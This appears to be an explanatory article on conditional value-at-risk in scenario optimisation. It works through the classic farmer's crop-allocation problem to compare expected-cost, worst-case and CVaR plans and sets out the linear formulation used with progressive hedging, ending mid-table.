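# Conditional value-at-risk in scenario optimisation, and its solution by progressive hedging

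## Planning against scenarios, and what expected cost leaves out

Scenario optimisation is a way of choosing a plan when its cost depends on uncertain future events, such as weather, demand or prices. The planner lists possible futures, assigns each a probability, and looks for one plan that does well across the whole list. It is part of stochastic programming, the branch of mathematical optimisation that treats uncertain quantities as random variables. Power companies, investors and transport planners use the method.

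Planning against scenarios usually means choosing the plan with the lowest average cost across them. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is instead the average cost over only the worst outcomes. Either measure is hard to minimise as a single problem when there are many scenarios, so the progressive hedging algorithm solves the scenarios separately and pulls their solutions towards one common plan.

### Scenarios and the order of decisions

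A scenario is one complete course of the uncertain events, with a known probability p. It might be a season's weather for a farmer, or a day of demand and wind for an electricity company. The probabilities sum to 1 and need not come from long records. Rockafellar and Wets (1987), in *Scenarios and Policy Aggregation in Optimization under Uncertainty*, the working paper that introduced progressive hedging, treat them as weights for the scenarios' relative importance. A planner who doubts the weights can change them and see how much the answer changes.

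A planner must make some decisions before the uncertainty is resolved and can postpone others. Biel and Johansson (2021), in *Efficient Stochastic Programming in Julia*, describe the usual two-stage order, in which the planner makes an initial (or first-stage) decision, observes what happens, and then chooses a correction, called a recourse action.

Nonanticipativity is the rule that a decision may depend only on what the planner knows when making it. In Rockafellar and Wets's formulation, if the planner cannot distinguish two scenarios at a given time, the decision at that time must be the same in both. In a two-stage problem, all scenarios therefore share one first-stage decision, and each has its own recourse decision.

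Write x for the first-stage plan and f_s(x) for its total cost in scenario s, with the best available recourse. The expected cost is the probability-weighted average

p₁f₁(x) + p₂f₂(x) + … + p_S f_S(x),

where S is the number of scenarios. A planner who minimises this sum and looks at nothing else is risk-neutral.

### The farmer's problem

The standard teaching example comes from John Birge and François Louveaux's textbook *Introduction to Stochastic Programming*. Researchers still try out methods on it, as in *Extracting Alternative Solutions from Benders Decomposition* (2025). A farmer has 500 acres for wheat, corn and sugar beets and must divide the land before knowing the season's weather. The farm's cattle need wheat and corn, which the farmer can grow or buy. Beets are for sale only, and a quota limits how many tons fetch the good price. Gamma-Opt's *The farmer's problem*, a chapter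 of open course notes, has the full data:

| | Wheat | Corn | Sugar beets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting cost ($ per acre) | 150 | 230 | 260 |
| Yield in a bad year (tons per acre) | 2 | 2.4 | 16 |
| Yield in an average year | 2.5 | 3 | 20 |
| Yield in a good year | 3 | 3.6 | 24 |
| Cattle feed required (tons) | 200 | 240 | – |
| Selling price ($ per ton) | 170 | 150 | 36 up to 6,000 tons, 10 beyond |
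| Buying price ($ per ton) | 238 | 210 | – |

The three kinds of year are equally likely, with yields 20% below average in bad years and 20% above average in good years. The acreages are the first-stage decision, and buying and selling after the harvest are the recourse.

The example simplifies by assuming that all three crops do well or badly together and that prices don't change with the weather. Bricker points out in *SLPwR*, a set of lecture slides on the problem, that prices would actually rise in a year of poor yields, which would partly offset the poor harvest for a farmer with grain to sell.

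To turn the story into an optimisation problem, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the acres of wheat, corn and beets. In each scenario let b₁ and b₂ be the tons of wheat and corn bought, v₁ and v₂ the tons of wheat and corn sold, v₃ the beets sold at 36 and v₄ the beets sold at 10. The cost in one scenario is then

150x₁ + 230x₂ + 260x₃ + 238b₁ + 210b₂ − 170v₁ − 150v₂ − 36v₃ − 10v₄.

Sales enter with a minus sign, so a profit of 48,820 is a cost of −48,820, and maximising expected profit is the same task as minimising expected cost. The land limit is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 500. For the bad year the remaining constraints are:

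- Wheat: 2x₁ + b₁ − v₁ ≥ 200
- Corn: 2.4x₂ + b₂ − v₂ ≥ 240
- Beets: v₃ + v₄ ≤ 16x₃ and v₃ ≤ 6,000

No quantity may be negative. The average and good years have the same constraints, with their own yields in place of 2, 2.4 and 16.

The extensive form is a single large optimisation problem that contains all scenarios at once. Here it includes all three years, each with its own purchases and sales and a third of the weight in the objective. The acreages carry no scenario label, which, as Gamma-Opt explains, keeps them from depending on weather that is not yet known. Progressive hedging starts from an equivalent version, in which each scenario gets its own copy of the acreages and extra constraints force the copies to agree.

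The farmer's extensive form has only 21 variables, which are 3 acreages plus 6 recourse quantities for each of 3 years. But the number of variables grows linearly with the number of scenarios. Biel and Johansson cite a 24-hour power scheduling problem with 16,384 scenarios, whose extensive form has 4 billion variables.

The farmer's cost function is convex, which matters for everything that follows. A cost function is convex if a blend of two plans never costs more than the same blend of their costs, so a plan halfway between two others costs at most the average of the two. The farmer's cost is convex because returns diminish. The first tons of corn save 210 each by replacing purchases and later tons earn 150; the first 6,000 tons of beets earn 36 each and the rest earn 10. A blend of two plans that fit on 500 acres also fits. In such a problem, a plan that no small change can improve is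 the best plan overall, so a solver cannot get stuck at a plan that is only locally best. Whole-number decisions remove this property. If each field could take only one crop, the halfway point between two permitted plans would often not be a permitted plan.

### The plan with the best expected profit

The risk-neutral plan is 170 acres of wheat, 80 of corn and 250 of beets. *Extra*, a worked notebook for the AMPL modelling language, lists the plan's profit as 48,820 in the bad year, 109,350 in the average year and 167,000 in the good one. The mean is 108,390.

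The bad year is worth checking by hand:

- Planting costs 170 × 150 + 80 × 230 + 250 × 260 = 108,900.
- The wheat harvest is 340 tons. The cattle eat 200, and the other 140 sell for 23,800.
- The corn harvest is 192 tons, 48 short of what the cattle need. Buying those 48 costs 10,080.
- The beet harvest is 4,000 tons, all within the quota, and sells for 144,000.

The profit is 23,800 + 144,000 − 10,080 − 108,900 = 48,820.

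No other plan has a higher mean, which can be shown without a solver. At these acreages, adding or removing an acre of wheat changes the mean profit by 2.5 × 170 − 150 = 275. An acre of beets is worth more, 20 × 36 − 260 = 460 on average, but only up to 250 acres, where a good year exactly fills the quota. On the next acre, the good year's 24 tons would sell at 10 each, and the average value drops to 252. An acre of corn is worth 328 just below 80 acres and 268 just above, because at 80 acres an average year exactly feeds the cattle. Moving an acre from any crop to any other therefore loses money on average, and because the problem is convex, no larger change can raise the mean either.

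### Three hindsight plans and no decision

A more obvious approach is to solve each year separately, as if the farmer knew the weather in advance. Gamma-Opt does this for all three. For a bad year, the best plan is 100 acres of wheat, 25 of corn and 375 of beets, for a profit of 59,950. For an average year, it is 120, 80 and 300 acres respectively, for a profit of 118,600. For a good year, it is about 183, 67 and 250 acres, for a profit of 167,667.

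Each of these profits is calculated as if the farmer knew the scenario before planting. Rockafellar and Wets would call the three solutions together an *admissible* policy, because each satisfies the constraints of its own scenario, but not an *implementable* one, because they require the farmer to plant differently in years that look identical at planting time. The beet acreage alone ranges from 250 to 375, and the three solutions give no basis for choosing which to use.

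The farmer could still commit to one of these plans and accept whatever weather comes. The table shows the resulting profits. AMPL reports the figures for the bad-year plan, and Bricker reports the mean for the average-year plan. The other new entries come from the same arithmetic as above.

| Acres of wheat / corn / beets | Bad year | Average year | Good year | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 / 80 / 250 (best mean) | 48,820 | 109,350 | 167,000 | 108,390 |
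| 100 / 25 / 375 (best for a bad year) | 59,950 | 86,600 | 113,250 | 86,600 |
| 120 / 80 / 300 (best for an average year) | 55,120 | 118,600 | 148,000 | 107,240 |
| 183⅓ / 66⅔ / 250 (best for a good year) | 47,700 | 107,683 | 167,667 | 107,683 |

The plan with the lowest average cost is not the best plan for any of the three years, so a forecaster who planned for just one of them would never recommend it. Its average cost is lowest because its differences from each year's best plan add little to the cost on average.

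Averaging the three hindsight plans gives a plan the farmer could carry out, with about 134 acres of wheat, 57 of corn and 308 of beets. Its mean profit is 103,717, which is 4,673 below the optimum and less than the farmer would get by planning for an average year or a good one. Rockafellar and Wets warn that, in general, an averaged plan solves a different problem from the one the planner cares about and is unlikely to be close to the right answer. Progressive hedging starts from this kind of average and then corrects it.

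If a perfect forecast arrived before every planting, the farmer would earn 115,406 on average, the mean of the three hindsight profits. Without a forecast, planning over all three scenarios earns 108,390 on average. Biel and Johansson compute the difference, called the expected value of perfect information, as 7,015.6. They also compute the value of the stochastic solution, which is how much more the farmer earns by planning over all three scenarios than by assuming average yields. It is 1,150 a year, about 1% of profit.

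### What the mean leaves out

The best-mean plan earns 1,150 more on average than the plan for average yields, but only because it earns 19,000 more in a good year. It earns 9,250 less in an average year and 6,300 less in a bad one. Suppose the farmer owes 50,000 in rent and loan payments at the end of the season. The plan for average yields (120/80/300) covers the debt in every year, while the best-mean plan (170/80/250) leaves the farmer short one year in three. The risk-neutral objective still ranks the best-mean plan higher, because it gives a dollar lost in the bad year the same weight as a dollar gained in the good one. For the same reason, a plan that earned 108,390 every year would only tie with the best-mean plan.

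There is still a reasonable argument for using the mean when a decision is repeated many times. *Two-stage stochastic program*, a lecture by Leclère (2021), gives the example of a newspaper seller who buys stock every morning. Over many mornings, the law of large numbers brings the average gain close to the expected gain, so maximising the expectation comes close to maximising the total. This seems right for the newspaper seller, but the argument is weaker for the farmer, who plants only once a year. It also depends on being able to carry a loss until better years make up for it, which a farm that fails after one bad harvest cannot do.

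Leclère also gives an example where the argument fails outright. A traveller must reach the airport within an hour to catch a flight. One route always takes 50 minutes; the other takes 40 minutes four times out of five and 70 minutes otherwise. The second route has a lower expected time, 46 minutes, but a one-in-five chance of missing the flight. Most people would take the first, which seems reasonable.

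The farmer's case is milder, since the farm makes a profit even in the worst year in the table. Whether an extra 6,300 in a bad year justifies giving up 1,150 on average depends on the farmer's debts and savings, and reasonable farmers could differ. Minimising expected cost ignores these differences and gives them all the same plan.

Looking only at the worst scenario leads instead to the 100/25/375 plan, which secures 59,950 in a bad year but gives up 21,790 of mean profit. It also makes the whole plan depend on the most extreme scenario listed, however improbable. CVaR offers a middle course between these two approaches, and mpi-sppy's *Risk Management (CVaR)*, the documentation of a current software package for such problems, applies it to this same three-year farmer. The planner first chooses a share of the worst outcomes, perhaps the worst third or the worst twentieth. CVaR is then the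 plan's average cost within that share, which expected cost does not show.

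## What CVaR measures and how to compute it

CVaR at level α, where 0 ≤ α < 1, is the average over the worst outcomes that make up 1 − α of the probability. For example, it averages the worst 5% of outcomes when α = 0.95 and the worst half when α = 0.5.

The cost at the boundary of that share is the value-at-risk (VaR), which is the smallest cost that the plan does not exceed with probability at least α. Write X for the cost of a fixed plan, which varies from scenario to scenario. Then

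VaR_α(X) = the smallest z for which P(X ≤ z) ≥ α.

Suppose the cost X is 1, 2 or 6, each with probability 1/3, and α = 0.5. The cost is at most 1 with probability 1/3, which is less than α, and at most 2 with probability 2/3, which is more than α. So VaR is 2.

Banks use VaR widely, and international banking regulations incorporate it (Rockafellar, *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, 2007). But VaR doesn't reflect how large the costs above it are. If the largest cost in the example were 600 instead of 6, VaR would still be 2. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) calls this a bias toward optimism in a measure that ought to be conservative.

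CVaR takes the costs beyond the boundary into account by averaging VaR over every level from α to 1:

CVaR_α(X) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_t(X) dt, with t running from α to 1.

In the example, VaR is 2 for levels between 0.5 and 2/3, an interval of length 1/6. It is 6 for levels above 2/3, an interval of length 1/3. The integral is 1/6 × 2 + 1/3 × 6 = 7/3, and dividing by 1/2 gives a CVaR of 14/3, or about 4.667. If the largest cost were 600 instead of 6, CVaR would be about 400.667.

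### Splitting the scenario at the threshold

In the example, CVaR is the average cost over the worse half of the probability. The scenario that costs 6 takes up 1/3, which leaves room for 1/6, or half of the scenario that costs 2. Averaging all the costs at or above VaR gives (2 + 6)/2 = 4, which is too low because those two scenarios have a combined probability of 2/3, more than the 1/2 that should count. Averaging only the costs strictly above VaR gives 6, which is too high because that scenario covers only 1/3.

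The correct average counts only part of the scenario at the threshold. For any list of scenarios, with v standing for VaR, the calculation is

CVaR_α(X) = [ (P(X ≤ v) − α) × v + the sum of p_s X_s over scenarios costing more than v ] / (1 − α).

*Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) gives a second example, with six equally likely costs and α = 7/12. The tail holds 5/12 of the probability. The two worst scenarios account for 4/12 and half of the third-worst for the remaining 1/12, so the three scenarios have weights of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 in the average.

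If costs vary continuously, no single cost has a positive probability, and the shortcut gives the right answer. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999) makes this assumption for simplicity. Their 2002 paper drops it, largely because planners often work from scenario lists.

The error in the shortcut depends on the level. For the costs 1, 2 and 6:

| Level α | VaR | Average of costs at or above VaR | CVaR |
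|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 3.667 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 4 | 4.667 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 4 | 5.333 |
| 0.66 | 2 | 4 | 5.922 |
| 0.67 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Raising the level from 0.66 to 0.67 triples VaR and raises the shortcut average by half, but barely changes CVaR. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that CVaR changes continuously with the level for any distribution of costs. They also prove that expected shortfall, as they define it, equals CVaR. They avoid the word "conditional" because, when a scenario has to be split, CVaR is no longer the average cost given some event.

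Names and notation for CVaR differ between papers. Rockafellar and Uryasev listed "mean shortfall" and "tail VaR" as other names for CVaR in 1999, but noted in 2002 that others had used the same two names for the two incorrect averages above. Acerbi and Tasche use α for the probability in the tail, so their 0.05 is 0.95 here. The three-cost list is a quick test of unfamiliar software. The program should return 4.667 at level 0.5 and 3.667 at level 0.25. If it returns 6 at level 0.25, it takes the level to be the size of the tail.

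### The minimisation formula

Computing CVaR by splitting the tail requires sorting the scenarios by cost, and the order can change whenever the plan changes. This is awkward inside an optimisation, where the plan is what the solver is looking for. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that needs no sorting:

CVaR_α(X) = the minimum over y of  y + E[max(0, X − y)] / (1 − α).

Here E is the expected value over the scenarios and y is an extra number, the threshold variable. One can think of y as a budget. The planner pays y in every scenario, plus a surcharged rate of 1/(1 − α) for each unit by which the cost exceeds the budget. At α = 0.5, overruns cost double. A budget of 0 for the costs 1, 2 and 6 gives 0 + 2 × 3 = 6, because the average overrun is 3. Other budgets give:

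| Budget y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overrun | 3 | 2 | 1.333 | 1 | 0 |
| y + 2 × average overrun | 6 | 5 | 4.667 | 5 | 6 |

The minimum is at y = 2, which is VaR, and its value is 4.667, which is CVaR.

To see why this always works, raise the budget slightly from y. The planner pays 1 more per unit of extra budget, and saves 1/(1 − α) per unit in every scenario that costs more than y. The slope just to the right of y is therefore

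1 − P(X > y)/(1 − α).

Just to the left of y, scenarios that cost exactly y also count as overruns, so the slope there is

1 − P(X ≥ y)/(1 − α).

The expression is convex in y, because max(0, X − y) is convex in y and averaging preserves convexity. A value of y therefore minimises it exactly when the left slope is at most zero and the right slope is at least zero. The condition on the right slope rearranges to P(X ≤ y) ≥ α, and the condition on the left slope to P(X < y) ≤ α. VaR is the smallest y that meets the first condition. It also meets the second, since every smaller y fails the first. VaR is therefore the smallest minimiser. In the example, the slope is −1/3 just below 2 and +1/3 just above it.

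It remains to check that the minimum value is CVaR. Put y = v, the VaR, into the formula. The overruns add up to the sum of p_s(X_s − v) over the scenarios that cost more than v. Collecting the terms in v gives

[ (1 − α − P(X > v)) × v + the sum of p_s X_s over those scenarios ] / (1 − α).

Since 1 − P(X > v) equals P(X ≤ v), this is exactly the average with the split scenario.

The minimiser is unique unless the probabilities of the lowest-cost scenarios add up to exactly α, in which case the expression is constant from the highest of their costs to the next cost. At α = 2/3, this happens because the costs 1 and 2 have a combined probability of 2/3. For any y between 2 and 6, the expression equals y + 3 × (6 − y)/3 = 6, so every budget in that interval is a minimiser. CVaR is 6, and VaR is 2, the left end of the interval.

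A solver may return any of these minimisers, so the y it reports is not always VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev recover VaR by taking the largest scenario cost that does not exceed the reported y. This works throughout the interval except at its upper end, where it gives 6 instead of 2. Simplex-based solvers stop at corners, so they may well return that upper end. It's therefore safer to compute VaR directly from the scenario costs once the plan is fixed.

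The formula also explains why CVaR is steadier than VaR. CVaR is the minimum value of an expression, and VaR is the point where that minimum occurs. A small change in the level or the plan changes the minimum value only slightly, but it can make the location jump from one end of a flat stretch to the other, as happens between levels 0.66 and 0.67 in the table.

### Level 0 and levels close to 1

At α = 0 there is no surcharge, because 1/(1 − α) is 1. In each scenario the planner then pays y + max(0, X − y) = max(y, X), the larger of the budget and the cost. CVaR at level 0 is therefore the minimum over y of E[max(y, X)].

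If y is at or below the lowest cost, max(y, X) equals X in every scenario, so the expression equals the expected cost E[X]. If y is above the lowest cost, max(y, X) is greater than X in at least one scenario and never less, so the expression is greater than E[X]. The minimum is therefore the expected cost, which is 3 for the costs 1, 2 and 6, and CVaR at level 0 is the risk-neutral objective.

Every y at or below the lowest cost achieves this minimum, so y is not unique and has no lower limit. For example, a budget of −1,000 does as well as a budget of 1. A solver that is working correctly can therefore return a strange value of y at level 0, and planners should not read it as a VaR. This value does not affect the plan or its cost. A CVaR program for the farmer's problem, run at level 0, should return a cost of −108,390, the negative of the best expected profit.

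As α approaches 1, CVaR approaches the worst cost. CVaR can't exceed the worst cost because it is an average of costs, and it can't be less than VaR, which rises to the worst cost as α approaches 1. (If costs have no upper limit, CVaR grows without limit too.)

With a finite list of scenarios, CVaR equals the worst cost once 1 − α is no larger than the probability of the worst scenario, because that scenario then fills the whole tail. For the farmer, with three equally likely years, this happens at every level from 2/3 upwards. Choosing α = 0.95 would therefore give pure worst-case planning, though it would look only moderately cautious. Even with 20 equally likely scenarios, CVaR at 0.95 still equals the worst cost.

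### CVaR as caution about the probabilities

There is another way to compute CVaR, which shows what a planner who minimises it is being cautious about. Give each scenario a weight q_s by which to multiply its probability. No weight may be negative or exceed 1/(1 − α), and the new probabilities p_s q_s must still sum to 1. CVaR is the highest expected cost that any such reweighting can produce:

CVaR_α(X) = the largest value of Σ p_s q_s X_s, with 0 ≤ q_s ≤ 1/(1 − α) and Σ p_s q_s = 1.

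At α = 0.5 no weight may exceed 2. For the costs 1, 2 and 6, the weights q = (0, 1, 2) give the largest expected cost. They change the probabilities from 1/3 each to 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so the expected cost is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 6 = 14/3, the same as before.

This form, known as the dual form, follows from the minimisation formula in two steps. First take any permitted weights and any budget y. Because the new probabilities sum to 1,

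Σ p_s q_s X_s = y + Σ p_s q_s (X_s − y).

In scenarios that cost more than y, the weight is at most 1/(1 − α). In the others, X_s − y is zero or negative, so the term is too. The right-hand side is therefore at most y + E[max(0, X − y)]/(1 − α). Since this bound holds for every y, no reweighting can give more than CVaR.

The second step is to find weights that reach CVaR. Scenarios costing more than VaR get the full weight 1/(1 − α), those costing less get 0, and the scenario at VaR gets whatever weight makes the new probabilities sum to 1. With these weights and y equal to VaR, every inequality in the first step becomes an equality. In the example, the scenario that costs 2 gets a weight of 1, half of the maximum, because half of its probability belongs to the tail.

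Sun, Yang and colleagues reach the same result for a wider family of risk measures in *Risk Minimization, Regret Minimization and Progressive Hedging Algorithms* (2019). They treat y as the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the new probabilities sum to 1, then use a minimax theorem to exchange the minimum over y with the maximum over q. This link between y and q is also why we can recover the scenario weights from the multipliers in progressive hedging.

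The dual form means that minimising CVaR is equivalent to minimising expected cost under the least favourable probabilities within a limit set by α. At α = 0.5, the planner allows for any scenario being up to twice as likely as stated. At α = 0, no weight may exceed 1, so every weight has to equal 1 and the planner uses the stated probabilities unchanged. As α approaches 1, the limit disappears, and all the probability can move to the worst scenario.

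For the farmer at α = 0.5, the least favourable probabilities are 2/3 for a bad year, 1/3 for an average year and 0 for a good one. With these probabilities, the best-mean plan (170/80/250) has an expected profit of (2 × 48,820 + 109,350)/3 = 68,997. The plan for average yields (120/80/300) has 76,280, the bad-year plan 68,833 and the good-year plan 67,694. The plan for average yields therefore ranks first of the four on CVaR, though it ranked third on mean profit. It earns more than the best-mean plan in bad and average years and less only in good years, which now have zero weight.

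This reading of CVaR seems useful when the probabilities are rough guesses, but it is a crude way to express doubt because it applies the same limit to a scenario based on a century of records as to one based on a guess. The weights multiply the existing probabilities, so no level of caution will make the plan account for a drought that isn't among the scenarios.

### Coherence and why convexity survives

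In the late 1990s Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed a set of conditions, called coherence, that a sensible measure of risk should meet. In Rockafellar's version for costs, they are:

- **Certainty:** If a plan costs the same amount in every scenario, its risk is that amount.
- **Monotonicity:** If one plan never costs more than another, its risk is not higher.
- **Convexity:** The risk of a blend of two costs is at most the same blend of their risks.
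- **Scaling:** Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- **Closedness:** If costs with risk at or below zero come ever closer to some cost, the risk of that cost is also at or below zero. For a finite list this follows from convexity.

Convexity and scaling together imply subadditivity, which means that the risk of two ventures combined is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Expected cost and worst-case cost are both coherent, though Rockafellar calls the first "feeble" and the second "severely conservative". The mean plus one standard deviation is not coherent, because it fails monotonicity. For example, suppose one plan always costs 0, while another costs 0 with probability 0.9 and saves 10 with probability 0.1. The second plan never costs more than the first, but its mean cost is −1 and its standard deviation is 3, so its measured risk is 2, against 0 for the first plan. The possible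 saving raises the standard deviation by more than it lowers the mean.

The dual form gives a short proof that CVaR meets all the conditions. For any fixed weights q, the sum Σ p_s q_s X_s is an ordinary average, so it equals the cost when the cost is constant, scales with the costs and never falls when a cost rises. Taking the largest of these averages preserves all three properties. It also gives subadditivity, because a single set of weights applies to the combined venture, while each separate venture is evaluated with the weights that give it the largest average.

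The same argument shows that CVaR keeps an optimisation problem convex. Suppose the cost f_s(x) is convex in the plan x for each scenario, as it is for the farmer. For fixed weights, Σ p_s q_s f_s(x) is a sum of convex functions with non-negative factors, so it is convex. CVaR is the largest of these sums over the allowed weights, and the maximum of convex functions is convex, so CVaR is convex in the plan, whereas VaR may not be.

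A small example shows the difference. A grower has hay worth 6 to store in two barns. There are three equally likely scenarios: barn A burns down, barn B burns down, or neither does. If a share x of the hay is in barn A, the losses are 6x, 6(1 − x) and 0. At α = 0.5:

| Share in barn A | Losses | VaR | Average of losses at or above VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 6, 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1/4 | 1.5, 4.5, 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
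| 1/2 | 3, 3, 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3/4 | 4.5, 1.5, 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 6, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The expected loss is 2 however the grower divides the hay. CVaR is lowest when the hay is split evenly, which halves the largest possible loss. VaR is highest at the even split and falls to 0 when all the hay is in one barn, so a grower who minimises VaR would store it all together. Minimising the shortcut average gives the same result, so splitting the threshold scenario changes the decision. Acerbi and Tasche give another counterexample to show that the shortcut average isn't subadditive in general.

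VaR also has two local minima in this example, one at each end. They are equally good here, but in larger problems some may be worse than others, and a solver may stop at a poor one. Rockafellar and Uryasev cite earlier work in which the VaR of an investment portfolio had several local minima.

VaR does suit some planners, though. The grower has a 2/3 chance of losing nothing with all the hay in one barn, but only a 1/3 chance with the hay split. A grower whom any loss would ruin should therefore prefer one barn, and VaR reflects this preference while CVaR does not. For most planners, a loss of 6 is worse than a loss of 3, so CVaR is the better guide for them.

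Another argument for VaR, made by Sarykalin and colleagues, is that its estimates are more stable than CVaR estimates, and that ignoring the extreme tail can help when the model of that tail is poor. CVaR depends on the highest costs, about which planners usually have the least data, and *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) identifies settings in which the resulting instability is intrinsic.

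## Writing the CVaR model and choosing how cautious to be

The minimisation formula gives the CVaR of one fixed plan. To find the plan with the lowest CVaR, the solver chooses the plan x and the budget y at the same time:

minimise over x and y:  y + Σ p_s × max(0, f_s(x) − y) / (1 − α).

Choosing the best y for each plan and then the best plan gives the same minimum as choosing both together, so one optimisation is enough. The only difficulty is the maximum, which a linear solver does not accept, so we replace it with one extra variable per scenario.

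### The linear rewrite

Starting from the extensive form, the modeller makes three changes:

1. Add a single variable y, shared by all scenarios and free to take any sign.
2. For each scenario add an excess variable e_s, with e_s ≥ f_s(x) − y and e_s ≥ 0.
3. Replace the objective with y + Σ p_s e_s / (1 − α).

The two constraints only require e_s to be at least zero and at least the overrun, f_s(x) − y. Increasing e_s raises the objective, so at the optimum each e_s takes the smallest value the constraints allow, max(0, f_s(x) − y).

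For the farmer in a bad year, the new constraint is

e ≥ 150x₁ + 230x₂ + 260x₃ + 238b₁ + 210b₂ − 170v₁ − 150v₂ − 36v₃ − 10v₄ − y.

The average and good years have the same constraint, each with its own purchases, sales and excess. Every term is linear, so a linear model stays linear. The farmer's model grows from 21 variables to 25.

The budget y has to be a first-stage decision, like the acreages, so that it is the same in every scenario. If each scenario had its own y, that y could equal the scenario's cost, leaving no excess, and the objective would become the expected cost. For the costs 1, 2 and 6, the model would return 3 instead of 4.667. This mistake is easy to make, and a solver will not report it.

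The variable y must also be allowed to take negative values when costs can be negative, but some solver interfaces give every variable a lower bound of zero unless the modeller removes it. The farmer's costs are negative because they are profits with the sign reversed. If y cannot go below zero, every plan that makes a profit in all three years has no overruns and an objective of exactly 0, so the model ranks these plans equally. The bound is harmless only when costs cannot be negative, as in the model of fuel imports, based loosely on India, in *Securing the Flow* (Sharma and Lau, 2026).

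A pure CVaR model can also return misleading recourse decisions. If a scenario costs less than y, its excess is already zero, so better recourse wouldn't improve the objective. The solver may leave wheat unsold in a good year, as long as that year's cost doesn't exceed y. Anyone reporting results should therefore fix the first-stage plan and minimise each scenario's cost again separately. The farmer's figures below are calculated this way.

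The rewrite stays linear only if the plan doesn't change the probabilities. If it does, the objective multiplies two unknowns, p_s and e_s. Khojaste, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, encountered this problem when planning gas-fired backup for offshore wind, where the operating policy determines how often each cost occurs. After a day on a small version with 24 time steps, a commercial solver still had a 17% gap between its best plan and its bound. They noticed that the problem becomes linear once the threshold is fixed, and proved that some optimal threshold equals one of the possible costs. Their method tries those costs in increasing order and stops when a higher threshold can no longer improve the result.

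Sharma and Lau also let the plan change the probabilities, but only through yes-or-no decisions about shipping routes. The product of a yes-or-no variable and a bounded quantity can be written exactly in linear form, so a standard mixed-integer solver can handle their model.

### As an objective, in a blend or as a limit

Pure CVaR is the simplest objective, but planners usually care about the average as well. The blended objective is

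λ × expected cost + β × CVaR,

with both weights non-negative. Only the ratio β/λ affects the plan, because multiplying both weights by the same number rescales the objective. With λ = 1, β is an exchange rate. It is the amount of expected cost the planner will accept in return for reducing CVaR by 1.

The meaning of λ varies between papers. Sharma and Lau put λ on CVaR and 1 − λ on the mean, while *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization for Long-Term Contract vs. Spot Allocation Decisions* (2025), a study of electricity purchasing, puts λ on the mean. A λ of 0.9 therefore gives most of the weight to CVaR in the first formulation and to the mean in the second. mpi-sppy has separate weights for the mean and CVaR, which both default to 1, and α defaults to 0.95.

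Blending in the mean also gives every scenario some weight, whereas pure CVaR can give a scenario a weight of 0. With λ + β = 1, the blend multiplies each scenario's probability by λ + βq_s, which is never below λ. Sun and colleagues study this family of measures, which have a lower bound on the weights, and note that they combine expectation and CVaR. The blend is also a simple case of mixed CVaR, Sarykalin and colleagues' term for a weighted average of CVaRs at several levels, because the expected cost is CVaR at level 0.

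The third option is to minimise expected cost while keeping CVaR under a limit L:

y + Σ p_s e_s / (1 − α) ≤ L.

The constraint doesn't need to minimise over y. CVaR is the smallest value the left side can take, so if some y keeps the left side within the limit, CVaR is within the limit too. When the limit does not bind, though, the solver may stop at a y that is far from the minimiser, and the left side will then overstate the plan's CVaR.

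Because CVaR is never below VaR, a plan that meets the limit costs no more than L with probability at least α. The planner gets this guarantee without the non-convexity of VaR. Sarykalin and colleagues also allow several limits at once, such as one on the worst tenth of outcomes and a looser one on the worst hundredth. Each level needs its own y and excess variables.

Patrón, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware stochastic scheduling of multi-market energy storage systems*, prefer a limit to a blend because, they argue, the weights in a blend are heuristic and guarantee nothing about the tail. They have a point, as managers can usually name a loss they could not bear more easily than a weight. But in a convex problem the two forms are closely related. Each binding limit has a shadow price, the expected cost saved by relaxing it by 1, and an optimal plan under the limit is also optimal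 for a blend with β equal to that price. In both forms, any guarantee covers only the scenarios in the list and the probabilities the planner gave them.

### The farmer's cautious plans

Two levels of α are enough to show how the farmer's plan changes. The tail holds the two worst years at α = 1/3 and only part of the worst year at α = 0.8.

| Objective | Acres of wheat / corn / beets | Bad year | Average year | Good year | Mean | Mean of two worst years |
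|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profit | 170 / 80 / 250 | 48,820 | 109,350 | 167,000 | 108,390 | 79,085 |
| CVaR, α = 1/3 | 100 / 100 / 300 | 56,800 | 117,500 | 147,000 | 107,100 | 87,150 |
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | 100 / 25 / 375 | 59,950 | 86,600 | 113,250 | 86,600 | 73,275 |

Under the middle plan, 100 acres of wheat and 100 of corn yield 200 and 240 tons in a bad year, exactly what the cattle need, so the farmer buys nothing at the high purchase price. In an average year, 300 acres of beets exactly fill the quota. The drawback is that in a good year the farmer sells 1,200 tons of beets above the quota at the low price.

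Checking the plan one acre at a time confirms that it is optimal at α = 1/3, where the bad and average years count equally and the good year not at all. An extra acre gains at most 232.50, when it is planted with wheat, and giving up an acre loses at least 247, when it is taken from corn, so moving land between crops cannot improve the plan.

Moving from the best-mean plan to the middle plan lowers mean profit by 1,290 and raises profit in the worst year by 7,980, so each extra dollar in the worst year costs about 16 cents of mean profit. Moving from the middle plan to the last plan lowers mean profit by another 20,500 and raises worst-year profit by only 3,150, or about $6.50 for each extra dollar. Few farmers would accept the second trade. The last plan also has the lowest average profit over the two worst years, so a farmer worried about poor seasons in general would be worse off with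 it than with the best-mean plan, which ignores risk.

The last plan is the worst-case plan from the first section, because with three equally likely years, the worst year makes up the whole tail whenever α is at least 2/3.

The same acre-by-acre comparison gives the best plan at every level of pure CVaR:

| Level α | Acres of wheat / corn / beets | Mean profit | Worst year |
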